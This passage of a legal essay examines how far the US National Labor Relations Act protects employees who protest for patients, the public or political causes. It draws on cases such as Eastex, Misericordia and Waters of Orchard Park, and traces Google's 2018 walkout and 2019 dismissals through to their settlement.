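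The provision offers little to AI staff who fear what a model will do after release, because the danger must be at their place of work. A technician who handles pathogens in a company's biology laboratory could use it if a containment system failed. So, in principle, could staff in a data centre with exposed high-voltage equipment. A researcher who believes that a new model threatens everyone, including the people in her building, would need objective evidence of an abnormal danger there. Forecasts and expert opinion about future systems would probably not suffice. The company's own test results would be better evidence, but only if they showed a danger to the people at work. No court appears to have considered such a claim.

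## Care workers protesting for patients: which causes the law covers

Section 502 covers danger at the place of work, but an employer's decisions can do the most harm to people elsewhere, such as customers or the public. Employees who stop work on those people's behalf have to rely on the phrase "mutual aid or protection" in Section 7. The Board has worked out much of what that phrase excludes in cases about nurses, therapists and counsellors. It has usually held that concern for patients is not enough, but a protest can be protected if it connects the patients' interests with the staff's own working conditions.

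### A newsletter in a Texas paper mill

The broadest statement of what Section 7 covers is the Supreme Court's decision in *Eastex, Inc. v. National Labor Relations Board* (1978). Eastex made paper products in Texas, and a union represented its production workers. In 1974 union officers asked to hand out a four-part newsletter in nonworking areas of the plant during nonworking time. The first and last parts urged support for the union. The second asked readers to write to legislators to oppose adding the state's "right-to-work" law, which bars contracts that make union membership compulsory, to the Texas constitution. The third criticised the President for vetoing a rise in the federal minimum wage from $1.60 to $2.00 an hour, and told workers to register to vote.

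Eastex refused because of the second and third parts. It argued that Section 7 covers only disputes between employees and their own employer about something the employer can change, and that it controlled neither the Texas constitution nor the minimum wage.

The Court rejected this argument by seven votes to two. Justice Lewis Powell wrote that the Act's definition of an employee extends beyond the staff of one company, so workers may act in support of people employed elsewhere. He added that Congress protected "mutual aid or protection" as well as collective bargaining because it knew workers often advance their cause outside bargaining. Employees may therefore take their concerns to courts, agencies and legislators to "improve their lot as employees".

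The benefit to the employees can be quite indirect. Eastex's workers already earned more than the proposed minimum wage, but the Court accepted the Board's reasoning that a higher minimum tends to raise negotiated wages, and that workers who support others may get help in their own later disputes.

Powell also wrote that at some point the connection with employees' interests becomes "so attenuated" that the clause no longer applies, and that the Board should find that point case by case. Judges may now be more willing to decide where that point is themselves, because in 2024 the Supreme Court told them to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes.

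In one footnote, Powell refused to exclude a subject merely because someone calls it political, since almost every issue can be described that way. But he accepted that some speech may be too purely political, or too remote from employees' concerns as employees, to qualify for protection. Another footnote cites a case about workers who wanted to distribute a political tract at a Ford plant. The Board ruled against them even though any election may eventually affect working conditions.

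The footnote about Ford also deals with method, and matters more for walkouts. In it, Powell quoted the labour law scholar Julius Getman, who was not persuaded that a subject falls outside the clause just because the employer has no control over it. Getman was more persuaded by the argument that employees should lose protection if they put economic pressure on such an employer. The Eastex workers only wanted to hand out a newsletter, so the Court did not have to decide whether the law would have protected a strike over the minimum wage.

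### The hospital report that won

Feinberg (1980) wrote the opinion in *Misericordia Hospital Medical Center v. National Labor Relations Board* for the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont. In June 1978 an accreditation body was due to inspect the New York hospital, whose access to federal Medicare money depended on the result. The body invited staff to comment, and some formed an Ad Hoc Patient Care Committee and wrote a report on "serious deficiencies in the quality of care". They criticised the emergency room and admissions policies, unsanitary facilities on several units, and a shortage of nurses.

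The hospital's chief executive, Dr Frank Cicero, called the report "vicious and venal" in front of several hundred employees and asked the staff of each unit it mentioned to stand while he replied to the charges. Two days later he told a meeting of head nurses that those responsible should apologise and resign. He then dismissed Antoinette Cafaro, a head nurse who had helped to write the report, telling her that she did not fit in with the hospital's goals. She had never been rated below satisfactory in her 15 years there.

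The hospital argued that the accreditation body's only job was to check patient care, so a report to it could not be about working conditions. The court disagreed, because the body's standards required enough nurses on duty at all times and premises that were safe and sanitary for staff as well as patients. When a ward is short of nurses, its patients get worse care and each nurse has more to do. The court said that patient care and working conditions often appear "inextricably intertwined" in health care, and it enforced the Board's order to reinstate Cafaro.

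The hospital also relied on *Jefferson Standard* (1953), the Supreme Court's ruling on disloyalty. The employees in that case had distributed a handbill attacking their company's business policies without mentioning its labour practices. In the nurses' case, the court found their report different because it discussed working conditions and seemed a responsible attempt to improve them. The nurses had also presented it to a body that monitors hospitals, whereas the handbill was aimed at the general public.

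Much of the report was about patients alone, and the workers who wrote it did not lose protection for including that material. This helps employees who want to put several demands in one letter, but there is probably a limit. The lower court in *Eastex* had said that some protected material would not protect a document that was otherwise "significantly not protected", and the Supreme Court declined to say whether that was right. Adding one sentence about workload to a long letter about something else may not be enough to protect it.

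### The hotline call that lost

*Orchard Park Health Care Center, Inc. d/b/a Waters of Orchard Park* (Battista, Liebman and colleagues, 2004) reviews other care cases in which the Board ruled against the employees. In *Lutheran Social Service of Minnesota* (1980), staff at a home for troubled young people objected to planned policy changes and thought that incompetent managers were threatening the quality of care and the children's welfare. The Board held that the "mutual aid or protection" clause does not cover these interests. It ruled the same way in 1982 on occupational therapists who complained about how a hospital ran its developmental learning programme, and in 1983 on nursing home employees who testified to state officials about alleged patient abuse.

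*Waters of Orchard Park* was a harder case because the heat affected the staff as well as the residents. The nursing home, near Buffalo in New York, had no central air conditioning in its older section. Temperatures there were in the high 80s Fahrenheit (about 31 Celsius) in late June 2002, and higher in the first days of July. Managers installed two portable air conditioners and supplied staff with bottled water. By the afternoon of 4 July, four residents had gone to hospital that week, and others were refusing to drink and taking off their clothes. The bottled water was locked in the office of the nursing director, who was away for the holiday.

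Kathleen Reed, a nursing assistant, felt ill, but her supervisor said nobody could go home. Carol Gunnersen, the nurse in charge of the unit, then dialled the state health department's Patient Care Hotline and tossed the phone to Reed. Reed pretended to be a resident's relative and said that staff had no water, that several residents were dehydrated and that she was very hot. The home suspended both women and later dismissed Reed.

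The Board dismissed their case by three votes to two. The majority agreed that the women had acted together, but held that their call did not concern their own working conditions. It noted that they had chosen a hotline for patient care and that Reed had posed as a relative. Both had testified that they were thinking of the residents, and Gunnersen said of the call, "It wasn't meant for the staff members." The majority distinguished *Misericordia* because the nurses there had complained about their own staffing levels. It said the Act might have protected Reed and Gunnersen if they had complained that thirst was making them unable to care for patients.

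One member of the majority, Ronald Meisburg, wrote separately that he had no doubt the women had done the right thing. He argued that patients' well-being is in effect the "product" of a health care facility. Factory workers may care strongly about the goods they make, but that does not make the nature of the goods a condition of their employment or something the employer must bargain over. He added that the Act is not a general whistleblower statute, and that New York had its own law against punishing care staff who report poor treatment.

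The dissenters, Wilma Liebman and Dennis Walsh, argued that the heat had changed the work itself, since supervisors had told staff to keep "pushing fluids" on the residents. The home had also posted a state notice requiring employees to report mistreatment, which in their view made reporting part of the job. They argued that a protest whose purpose is to change a working condition does not lose protection because the employees' motive was concern for someone else. They relied on *Parr Lance*, in which an ambulance crew had refused to work in a vehicle without proper equipment. In that case, the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, said in 1983 that employees may describe a problem solely in terms of patients and still be protected if it relates to a working condition.

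The dissenters seem to have the better argument on these facts. Staff and residents were in the same hot rooms, Reed was ill, and she mentioned the lack of water for staff during the call. The majority said the women's testimony only confirmed what the objective facts showed, but the facts it emphasised were mostly about how Reed presented herself on the phone, not about conditions on the unit. The decision still appears to be Board law, and the present Republican majority has little reason to overturn it.

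### The test and its weak points

Meisburg later became the Board's General Counsel and wrote the clearest version of the test in *Guideline Memorandum Concerning Unfair Labor Practice Charges Involving Political Advocacy* (2008). It requires a "direct nexus" between the specific issue that employees raise and a specifically identified employment concern of their own. Employees who rely on the Act must therefore name a concern about their jobs and show that their cause directly affects it.

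In *Five Star Transportation*, a 2007 case, school bus drivers wrote to their school district about a new contractor. The law protected the drivers who feared that the company would not keep their existing working conditions, but not those who raised only general concerns about the children's safety.

The law can cover causes that do not look like labour issues. In *Kaiser Engineers* (1974), the Board protected an engineer who had written to members of Congress on behalf of his colleagues to oppose a competitor's attempt to obtain visas for foreign engineers, which the colleagues thought would threaten their job security. In 1989 it protected an employee who had testified to a Senate committee about environmental laws, because those laws directly affected people who handled toxic materials at work. By contrast, according to Fisher Phillips, a law firm that advises employers, the General Counsel's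 legal advisers recommended dismissing a charge involving an employee who had testified to a local council in favour of a policy reform. The advisers found no connection with anyone's employment.

One weakness of the test is that it rewards careful wording. Two nurses on the same understaffed ward may get different results if one says she has too many patients and the other says the patients are being neglected. An organiser with a good lawyer will mention workload, while someone who acts on impulse, or who testifies frankly that she was not thinking of herself, may lose. *Parr Lance* reduces this problem, but the majority in *Waters* read that case more narrowly.

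The test also leaves unclear how direct the connection must be. In *Eastex* it was enough that the minimum wage might influence the pay of people who already earned more, but the nurses in *Waters* were not protected even though they were working in the heat they reported. Courts and the Board can also disagree about the same evidence. When a union organiser told a city board that a non-union contractor had to post a bond, the Board thought this was protected because it would help unionised workers compete for jobs. In 2002 a federal appeals court disagreed, finding too little evidence of the connection.

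A further difficulty arises when employees protest for people who work alongside them but are not employees. In a 2019 case about Amnesty International, the Board held that staff were not protected when they petitioned for the organisation to pay its unpaid interns. In 2023, under a Democratic majority, the Board overruled that decision in *American Federation for Children* and held that employees may support non-employees if this can also benefit the employees. Staff who campaign for interns' pay can argue that unpaid labour holds down their own wages. A similar argument is harder to make for customers, or for people who will never enter the workplace.

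Professional duties can link patients' safety to care workers' own jobs. The ambulance crew in *Parr Lance* could have been sued or lost a required certificate if missing equipment had kept them from giving adequate care, so the danger to patients also threatened the crew's jobs. Software engineers and AI researchers rarely need a licence to work, so most of them could not use this argument.

By this test, a demand for more staff on an overstretched AI safety team resembles the *Misericordia* report, and a demand to delay a risky model resembles the hotline call. However, the blog Astral Codex Ten argues that many safety issues are also workplace issues.

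### Protests over who manages the firm

Employees sometimes walk out because their employer has dismissed a good manager or kept a bad one. Owners are normally free to choose managers, and supervisors are not employees under the Act. But the Board and the courts ask how the manager affects the protesters, because a supervisor who sets shifts, hands out work or ignores hazards can affect the staff's conditions more than most written policies do.

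In *Damon House* (1984), counsellors at a drug treatment centre wrote a letter attacking its executive director and his effect on the adolescent residents. The Board found the letter unprotected because it was about the residents' living conditions. In *Dreis & Krump* (1976), by contrast, the Seventh Circuit protected a worker who had alerted colleagues to supervisors' failings that could affect safety and performance on the job.

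Courts have been stricter when employees walked out than when they protested in writing. In *Dobbs Houses* (1963), the Fifth Circuit refused to protect waitresses who left work in protest at the loss of their supervisor. In *Bob Evans Farms* (1998), restaurant staff walked out during the dinner shift after a popular supervisor lost her job. The Seventh Circuit accepted that losing her could affect their working conditions, but it found the mid-shift walkout out of proportion to the complaint and refused to enforce the Board's order.

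These rulings are hard to reconcile with *Washington Aluminum*, in which the Supreme Court said the wisdom of a walkout was irrelevant. Their best defence is that the choice of a manager is at the edge of what Section 7 covers, so employees need to use milder methods. But in *Trompler* (2003), the Seventh Circuit itself later upheld an order protecting machine-shop workers who had walked out over a supervisor's conduct. Employees are more likely to be protected if they complain about how a manager affects their work than if they say they like or dislike the manager.

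The connection is weaker still for senior executives, whom most staff never deal with. In November 2023 more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to resign unless the board reinstated Sam Altman as chief executive. He returned within days, so nobody tested whether the Act protected the employees. Those who did not report to him would have had to show how his removal affected their terms of employment. Their best evidence might have been that the crisis endangered a planned sale of employees' shares.

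### Leaving work for a political cause

Meisburg wrote his memorandum in response to charges from 2006. Thousands of employees, many of them immigrants, had taken time off to join rallies against proposed immigration legislation, and some employers had disciplined them. He thought the subject of the rallies was protected because the marchers, like the engineers in *Kaiser*, could reasonably fear for their jobs. The legislation would have imposed heavy penalties on employers who failed to check workers' documents, and many observers predicted that companies would avoid hiring even lawful immigrants. Colleagues who were not immigrants were also covered if they joined in support.

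But he did not think that the Act protected them for leaving work. He saw a strike as an economic weapon that employees use to try to get something from their employer. If restaurant workers walk out to demand better shifts, the owner can end the dispute by changing the shifts, but if they walk out to demand that Congress reject a bill, the owner loses the day's business and has no way to settle. He supported this distinction with Getman's remark from *Eastex* and with the rules against secondary boycotts, which shield companies from pressure in disputes they cannot resolve.

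His memorandum treats three situations differently:

- Employees who campaign in their own time and in non-work areas, without causing disruption, are protected.
- Employees who campaign while on duty must follow lawful work rules that the employer applies neutrally.
- Employees who leave or stop work to campaign may also have to follow such rules.

All three assume that the campaign concerns a specific issue related to a specific employment concern. Whether an ordinary attendance rule is a good defence therefore depends on whether the employer controls what the workers are demanding. Such a rule was no defence in *Washington Aluminum*, where the machinists wanted heating that the company could provide. Employers could rely on similar rules in several of the 2006 cases. For example, the General Counsel's office had a charge involving an Applebee's restaurant dismissed because the employees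 had walked off the job without permission.

The rule must be neutral both as written and as applied. A company that normally gives a warning for a missed shift cannot safely dismiss workers who missed one to attend a rally related to their jobs. Staff can avoid the problem by requesting leave in the usual way or demonstrating after work.

The memorandum is open to challenge because it relies heavily on analogy. *Can a Bumper Sticker Get You Bumped?*, from Littler, a law firm that represents employers, says that case law gives only marginal support to the part about employers' control. Sympathy strikes are a counterexample to that part. An employer usually has no power to settle another company's dispute, but it generally can't dismiss employees for refusing to cross that company's picket line, though it may replace them. Meisburg answered that Congress had expressly preserved the right to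 refuse. His answer explains the exception, but it also shows that the Act does not always require the employer to control the outcome.

The memorandum sets out a prosecutor's policy, not a Board ruling, so later General Counsels can take a different view. In 2021 the acting General Counsel, Peter Sung Ohr, cited a one-person strike by a pizza-shop employee who went to a demonstration for a $15 minimum wage as an example of protected activity. Her employer could not change the law, but it could have paid her $15 an hour itself. This suggests that employees who walk out over legislation could benefit from also asking their employer for something it has the power to grant.

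A protest can satisfy one part of Meisburg's analysis but fail the other. Warehouse staff who walk out for a higher federal minimum wage are acting on a protected subject, but their employer cannot grant the demand. Google could have acted on its staff's objections to government contracts, but it was much less clear that the contracts affected their working conditions.

### "BLM" on an apron

After Minneapolis police killed George Floyd in 2020, the home improvement chain Home Depot told an employee near the city to remove the letters "BLM", for Black Lives Matter, from a work apron. The dispute raised the question of whether a slogan from a national political movement can also be a protest about conditions in one store.

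The Board ruled in February 2024 that Section 7 protected the lettering. According to the law firm Duane Morris, the Board reasoned that the lettering accompanied group concerns about racial mistreatment at the store, including vandalism of Black History Month displays. On this reasoning, the lettering might not have been protected at a store where nobody had raised such concerns.

Home Depot also argued that "special circumstances" justified its order. Under this doctrine, an employer may ban a message otherwise protected by the Act if it conflicts with a legitimate business interest. The Board rejected the defence because it found no evidence of an imminent safety risk or serious conflict among staff. It also doubted that customers would see the letters as contrary to the company's image, since Home Depot encouraged employees to personalise their aprons.

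In November 2025 the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Minnesota and six other states, vacated the Board's decision and sent the case back. Proskauer's *Context Matters Eighth Circuit Backs Home Depot's Ban on BLM Apron Message* reports that the court thought the Board had wrongly rejected the company's defences. According to Particle's news summary, *Eighth Circuit Vacates NLRB Order in Home Depot 'BLM' Apron Case*, the court relied on the local unrest, how close the store was to where Floyd died, and polarised views among staff and customers. The summary also mentions a dress code that barred pro-police messages as well as "BLM".

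The court seems to have reasoned that special circumstances justified Home Depot's request, as the ABA Journal reports. But it returned the case to the Board for a new decision and, according to Particle's summary, left open whether the Act protects "BLM" lettering in the first place. The Board's order therefore no longer stands, but the court does not appear to have rejected the theory behind it, that a political slogan can gain protection from a local workplace dispute. Some accounts, including the ABA Journal's, still treat the ruling as a complete victory for the company.

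The ruling has limited relevance to walkouts, because the special circumstances defence concerns what employees display while they are working, often in front of customers, and employees who walk out are no longer on the shop floor. If the same staff had walked out to demand that managers deal with vandalism of the Black History Month displays, they would have had a strong claim under *Washington Aluminum*, because the complaint concerned their workplace and the company could act on it.

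### The narrow and broad readings

On the narrow reading, Section 7 protects people only when they act for their own interests as employees or for those of other workers. The best argument for this reading is that a broader rule would be hard to limit. Almost anything a company does may trouble its staff, and if shared concern were enough, the Board would have to protect strikes over a company's prices, political donations and choice of customers. Congress passed the Act to deal with conflict between employers and workers over the terms of work. Meisburg warned that treating political disputes as labour disputes would encourage strikes as a way to settle them.

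Supporters of the narrow reading can also argue that whistleblower laws are better suited to protecting the public. Those laws can specify which dangers count, who should receive a report and what compensation the employee can claim. But many harms are legal, or involve technology that no regulator yet covers, and whistleblower laws may not protect an employee who protests about them.

The best argument for the broad reading is that employees care about more than their pay and hours. According to the dissent in *Waters*, the legal scholar Cynthia Estlund argued in 1992 that workers who express shared concerns about how their enterprise affects the world are acting for mutual aid or protection. Nurses and other professionals have ethical duties to the people they serve. Many nursing aides and child care workers accept low pay partly because they find it satisfying to do good. If their employer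 makes them do the job badly, they lose part of what they took the job for. Estlund also thought that public criticism can serve a company's long-term interests, and so those of its staff.

Meisburg's comparison with factory goods is weakest when employees have to carry out the harmful act themselves. A nurse who must leave a patient in a dangerously hot room has been told how to do her work, which is close to the ordinary meaning of a working condition. The same could be said of an engineer whose manager orders her to disable a safety check. The argument would be much weaker for an accountant at the same company who objects to the product but has no part in making it. A rule that protected only employees whose own tasks were at issue would be easier to limit than Estlund's, but the Board has not adopted one.

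The broad reading also has less support for strikes than for speech. Estlund's article is about freedom of expression, and *Eastex* concerned a newsletter. Getman's objection to economic pressure does not apply when the company controls its own product, so someone who accepts Estlund's view of the subject could consistently protect walkouts too. But the Board would have to go well beyond its existing cases to do that. For now, employees who want to stop work for the sake of patients, users or the public need a genuine complaint about their own jobs that their employer can fix, and they should raise it before they leave.

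## Google: the 2018 walkout and the 2019 dismissals

In three large campaigns between early 2018 and late 2019, Google employees opposed a Pentagon contract, walked out over the company's handling of sexual harassment, and petitioned against work for US border agencies. Google let the Pentagon contract lapse and gave up forced arbitration, which had kept harassment claims out of court. But in late 2019 it fired five activists, three of whom had led the border petition. Their case could have established whether the National Labor Relations Act (NLRA) protects staff who object to their employer's customers, but it ended in private settlements before any judge ruled on the question.

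### Project Maven

Project Maven, a Pentagon programme begun in 2017, used machine learning to identify people, vehicles and other objects in drone footage. Google supplied software for it. In April 2018 employees wrote to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asking him to cancel the work and promise that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. About 4,000 people signed the letter, and about a dozen resigned. Google said the software only flagged images for human review and was for non-offensive uses.

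On 1 June Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. Within a week Pichai published AI principles that ruled out work on weapons. Google dropped that pledge in February 2025.

Google is not known to have disciplined anyone for signing, so nobody tested whether the Act covered the letter. Signing a petition is much milder than striking, but the letter would probably still have failed the direct-nexus test that the Board's lawyers use for political causes, because it was about what the Pentagon might do with Google's software and hardly touched on the signatories' own jobs.

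According to press reports that June, nine engineers in Google's cloud division refused to build a security feature that the company needed in order to bid for sensitive military work, and managers postponed it. Under *Elk Lumber*, Google could lawfully have fired all nine for refusing an assignment while drawing full pay. It probably gave way more because such engineers were hard to replace than because of their legal position.

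### The walkout of 1 November 2018

On 25 October 2018 the *New York Times* reported that Google had given Andy Rubin, the creator of its Android phone software, a $90 million exit package in 2014 after finding an allegation of sexual misconduct against him credible. Rubin denied the allegation. A week later employees left their desks at 11:10 a.m. local time, so the protest began in Asia and moved west. The gatherings were generally short, and people went back to work the same day.

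Miller, in *Google to NLRB*, puts the turnout at 20,000, about a fifth of the workforce of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Miller helped to run Coworker.org, a group that supports workplace campaigns, and the figure appears to be the organisers' own estimate. She describes how employees planned the protest in a few days with Gmail and shared documents, which let people in different offices write the demands together. There were five:

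1. An end to forced arbitration of harassment and discrimination claims, and a right to bring a colleague or other supporter to meetings with human resources.
2. A commitment to end inequality in pay and opportunity.
3. A public report on sexual harassment at the company.
4. A clear and uniform process for reporting sexual misconduct safely and anonymously.
5. A chief diversity officer who reports directly to the chief executive, and an employee representative on the board.

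Pichai had told staff they would have the support they needed to take part, so nobody had to rely on the Act to keep their job that day. On 8 November he made arbitration optional for individual claims of sexual harassment and assault. Staff with other discrimination claims still had to arbitrate, and employees kept pressing for change. In February 2019 Google announced that from 21 March it would stop requiring its employees to arbitrate disputes with the company. The outside firms that employ many of the people in Google's offices could keep their own arbitration agreements. Google did not put an employee on the board.

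### Why the Act covers harassment and arbitration

Under compulsory arbitration, employees must take legal claims against their company to a private decision-maker instead of a court, and the proceedings are usually held in private. This is an ordinary term of employment, which the company can remove at any time. In May 2018, in *Epic Systems*, the Supreme Court held that the NLRA does not stop employers from requiring staff to arbitrate individually. Google could therefore keep its policy, but its staff could still protest against it, just as they may strike over a lawful wage. In 2022 Congress gave employees the right to take sexual harassment and assault claims to court even if they had signed an arbitration agreement.

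Harassment is as clearly a working condition as the heating in a machine shop. It is less obvious whether colleagues who have not been harassed themselves are acting for "mutual aid or protection" when they help someone who has. The NLRB answered this in *Fresh & Easy Neighborhood Market, Inc* (2014), where an employee had sought her co-workers' help with a sexual harassment complaint. The judge thought Section 7 did not cover her conduct, and the Board reversed him on that point. Kaplan explains in *NLRB Expands Reach of NLRA* that the employee had only asked colleagues to help her preserve evidence and intended to bring the complaint herself. The Board reasoned, much as the Supreme Court had in *Eastex*, that people who help a colleague with her grievance can expect help with their own.

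The decision also supports judging a protest's purpose objectively. Ohr (2021), in *Effectuation of the National Labor Relations Act Through Vigorous Enforcement*, a memorandum he wrote as the Board's acting General Counsel, cites it for the rule that employees' "subjective motives are irrelevant". A Google engineer who walked out purely from sympathy with women in another office would therefore have had the same protection as those women. Ohr also mentions a 2016 opinion from the agency's legal advisers that racial bias affects every term of employment. That reasoning would cover the walkout's complaints about race.

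The demands about the diversity officer and the board were closer to questions of who runs the company. They would have been harder to defend on their own, but they accompanied complaints that were plainly about work, as in the *Misericordia* nurses' report. The form of the walkout was also legally safe because the organisers had called a single stoppage. Employees in Singapore or London had to rely on their own countries' laws, since the Act generally does not cover people who work abroad.

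The organisers' legal position was weaker where they relied on Google's own software. Under Board precedent at the time, employees had a right to organise through work email in their own time. The Los Angeles Times (2019) reported in January 2019 that Google had asked the Board to narrow this right, in response to a 2017 complaint about its workplace policies. The walkout's organisers said Google would be "complicit in limiting the rights of working people across the United States". That December, in a case about a Las Vegas hotel, the Board ruled that employers may generally bar staff from using company email to organise.

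### What happened to the organisers

In April 2019 two of the walkout's organisers, Meredith Whittaker and Claire Stapleton, told colleagues that Google was punishing them. Whittaker led a research group at Google and had co-founded the AI Now Institute at New York University. She said Google had told her to give up her work on AI ethics if she wanted to stay. Stapleton, a marketing manager at YouTube, said she had been told she would lose half the people who reported to her, and that managers later suggested medical leave although she was not ill. By her account, Google reversed the demotion after she hired a lawyer. Google denied retaliating against either of them. On 1 May, staff held a sit-in against retaliation, and by the end of July both women had left.

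Neither allegation led to a Board ruling. If either woman had filed a charge, Google could have argued that she was a statutory supervisor, since Stapleton had people reporting to her and Whittaker ran a group. If that argument had succeeded, the Act would not have protected her for organising the walkout, even though it protected the thousands who joined it. This gap is serious because organisers of large protests are often senior people whom colleagues already know and trust.

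### The border petition and the five dismissals

In the summer of 2019, three Google software engineers, Paul Duke, Rebecca Rivers and Sophie Waldman, began looking into the company's supply of cloud software to US Customs and Border Protection. They drafted a petition demanding that Google pledge not to work with that agency or others that enforce immigration law, and nearly 1,500 employees signed it (Anonvox, 2021, a blog that reposted Vox's reporting).

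Union organising was growing at the same time. In September, about 80 employees of the contractor HCL America who worked at Google's Pittsburgh offices voted to join the United Steelworkers. Google had hired IRI Consultants, a firm that advises employers on resisting unions. Laurence Berland, another engineer, signed up for alerts about changes to certain colleagues' calendars to find out what the consultants were doing.

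On 25 November Google dismissed Berland, Duke, Rivers and Waldman. In an email to staff, quoted in Fortune (2019), the company accused the four of "clear and repeated violations" of its data security policies. It suspended a fifth engineer, Kathryn Spiers, the same day and dismissed her on 13 December. She had written a browser notice telling colleagues who opened Google's community guidelines or the IRI website that they had a right to take part in "protected concerted activities". Three months earlier Google had settled another Board case by agreeing to remind its staff of much the same right.

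| Employee | What Google objected to | The employee's account | First decision by the Board's lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berland | Tracking colleagues' calendars | He was investigating the anti-union consultants | Took up his claim |
| Spiers | Altering an internal security tool | She was telling colleagues about their rights | Took up her claim |
| Duke, Rivers and Waldman | Searching for and sharing documents outside their jobs | The documents were open to all staff and concerned the border contract | Rejected their claims |

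### Security rules or a pretext

Google said that it had fired five people for misusing their access to its systems. It did not claim that it could fire people for discussing working conditions. It accused Berland of misusing access to other people's calendars. According to Engadget's *Labor agency alleges Google illegally fired two workers who tried to organize*, it said that Spiers had "abused privileged access to modify an internal security tool". Spiers said that writing such notices was part of her job.

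The workers replied that Google had written or enforced the rules to catch them. Until then the company had let its staff read far more than most employers do, and Duke, Rivers and Waldman said that any of its more than 100,000 employees could have opened the files they found. They also denied sending anything outside the company. The Board's regional office agreed that the documents were "employee accessible".

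That finding did not settle the matter, because the Board had said in *Ridgely Manufacturing* (1973) that employees may use information they come across in the normal course of their work to organise, but have no right to the employer's confidential records. An engineer who opens a file through a company-wide search falls between these two cases. She did not break in, but she may have had no work reason to look, and Google described what the three had done as "systematic searches".

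Under the *Wright Line* test, the issue is whether Google would have fired them anyway. The best evidence would have been how it treated employees who had not protested but had browsed colleagues' calendars or read documents unrelated to their work. If Google had usually ignored such behaviour or only given a warning, its security explanation would have looked weak. Duke similarly told Vice that the case depended on whether Google had enforced its policy against people because they were organising.

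The Board's regional director, Jill Coffman, alleged in a complaint of 2 December 2020 that Google managers had spied on slides supporting the HCL union drive, and that investigators had questioned employees on 13 November about their access to calendars and documents. She also alleged that Google had applied its data classification policy selectively and, to discourage organising, had forbidden staff to open each other's calendars without a business purpose. The World Socialist Web Site (2020), which is hostile to both Google and the Board, describes the complaint in detail.

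Berland testified that, before his dismissal, he had told Google's investigators he looked at the calendars because he was worried the company was violating employees' rights (Eidelson, 2021, *Google settles with employee who said he was fired over activism*). Google therefore knew he was looking into a labour matter when it fired him. It could still argue that monitoring many colleagues' calendars was an unreasonable way to investigate, and a blog post under the name of its chief legal officer, Kent Walker, said the tracking had caused "a lot of stress". Walker later swore that others had written the post and that he had only approved it.

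### The case from complaint to settlement

At first the Board's lawyers took up only the claims of Berland and Spiers. Berland had been investigating an anti-union consultant and Spiers had publicised Section 7, so their actions were clearly linked to employees' own interests. Duke, Rivers and Waldman had campaigned against a customer. According to their lawyer, Laurie Burgess, the agency's legal advisers concluded that this was not protected, and the General Counsel's office under President Trump's appointee, Peter Robb, rejected their claims.

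President Biden fired Robb in January 2021 and replaced him with Ohr. In a memorandum of 31 March, Ohr told regional offices that political and social advocacy can be protected if it has a "direct nexus" to employees' interests as employees. Meisburg had used the same phrase in 2008, but Ohr intended to apply it more generously. In May he revived the three claims, and Gizmodo's *Biden's NLRB to Google* quotes his view that the company had "arguably violated" the law by dismissing the engineers. The regional office added the claims to the complaint in June. The three got a hearing because the General Counsel had changed, as no court or Board decision had altered the law in between.

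The trial opened in August 2021, and Bloomberg's *Google Says Staff Have No Right to Protest Its Choice of Clients* reports both sides' opening arguments. Al Latham, for Google, argued that the dismissals would have been lawful even if the protest had caused them. He said he knew of no case in the Board's eight decades that protected a protest about an employer's choice of customer, and he called the petition "purely political". He also argued that Google had fired the engineers for opening confidential files.

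Tracy Clark, for the General Counsel, answered that Google's stated ethics were a key reason the activists had taken their jobs. She said they had organised because of the company's old motto, "Don't Be Evil", and because they wanted safety for their colleagues at work and for the communities affected by border policy. The General Counsel was therefore arguing that the Act protected the protest, although the same office had concluded the opposite under Robb.

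Clark's argument resembles Estlund's view that people who care about what their company does have a stake in it as employees. The argument suited Google better than most companies because Google's code of conduct ended with an instruction to staff to speak up if they saw something they thought was not right. Three of the engineers relied on that code in a separate lawsuit, claiming that Google had broken a contract with them. But the argument is hard to limit, because nearly every large company publishes a statement of its values. If employees could turn such statements into working conditions, companies might stop publishing them.

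The organisers also said they were acting for the many immigrants who work at Google. This kind of argument had succeeded in cases about immigration rallies because the proposed laws threatened the marchers' jobs, but selling cloud software to a border agency did not obviously threaten any Google employee's job. Under existing precedent, the judge would probably have found the petition unprotected on its own.

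Clark's office also alleged that Google had punished the activists for creating an online form on which colleagues could raise concerns about working conditions, for organising a protest on company premises, and for reviewing the code of Spiers's notice. The engineers could have won on those grounds without the judge addressing the border contracts. Wilma Liebman, who had dissented in *Waters of Orchard Park* and later chaired the Board, told Vox that the claims would push the limits of precedent and might take years to resolve.

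The trial then stalled over documents. The workers had subpoenaed Google's records of its dealings with IRI, which the company called Project Vivian, and Google withheld 1,507 of them as confidential communications with its lawyers. According to the Los Angeles Times (2021), the Board had another judge, Paul Bogas, review each one. In rulings in November 2021 and January 2022, he ordered Google to hand over more than 250, not all 1,507 as some news reports wrongly say. He called Google's claim of privilege "to put it charitably, an overreach", according to Computer Weekly. In one of the documents, Google's director of employment law described the project's aim as convincing employees "that unions suck".

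These records could have helped prove hostility to organising, which the General Counsel must show under *Wright Line*. They would have been less useful on the border petition, because an employer hostile to unions can still fire someone for an unprotected protest. Google asked on 3 February for permission to appeal against the disclosure order, according to the NLRB's docket for *Google, LLC and Alphabet Inc., a single employer*.

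The parties settled in March 2022, and the documents stayed private. Berland had already settled separately in 2021. Vice's *Google Settles With 4 Engineers Over Complaint It Fired Them for Organizing* reports that the final agreement covered six engineers, including the four other people Google had dismissed and one who still worked there. The terms are secret, and none of the dismissed engineers got their jobs back. The three who had sued over "Don't Be Evil" withdrew that case. A judge closed the trial on 19 March without deciding whether the dismissals were lawful or whether the petition was protected.

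Burgess called it a victory and said that the workers had Google "by the jugular". Spiers was less satisfied. She had spent two years on the case because she wanted her job back, and she told Vice that Google could dismiss anyone it liked if it was prepared for a legal battle. Her complaint is fair, because an employer with Google's money can afford to put off reinstatement and back pay for years, while a dismissed engineer usually has to find another job.

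Ohr's memorandum did not last either. HR Law Watch's *NLRB Acting General Counsel Rescinds Numerous Biden-Era Guidance Memoranda* (2025) lists it among more than a dozen that William Cowen, the acting General Counsel under President Trump, withdrew on 14 February 2025, citing the agency's backlog. Cowen could not change the Board's precedents, but he removed the instruction for regional offices to pursue cases like this one. Workers fired today for opposing a customer would be in much the same position as Duke, Rivers and Waldman were when Robb's office turned them down.

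### Waves of protest

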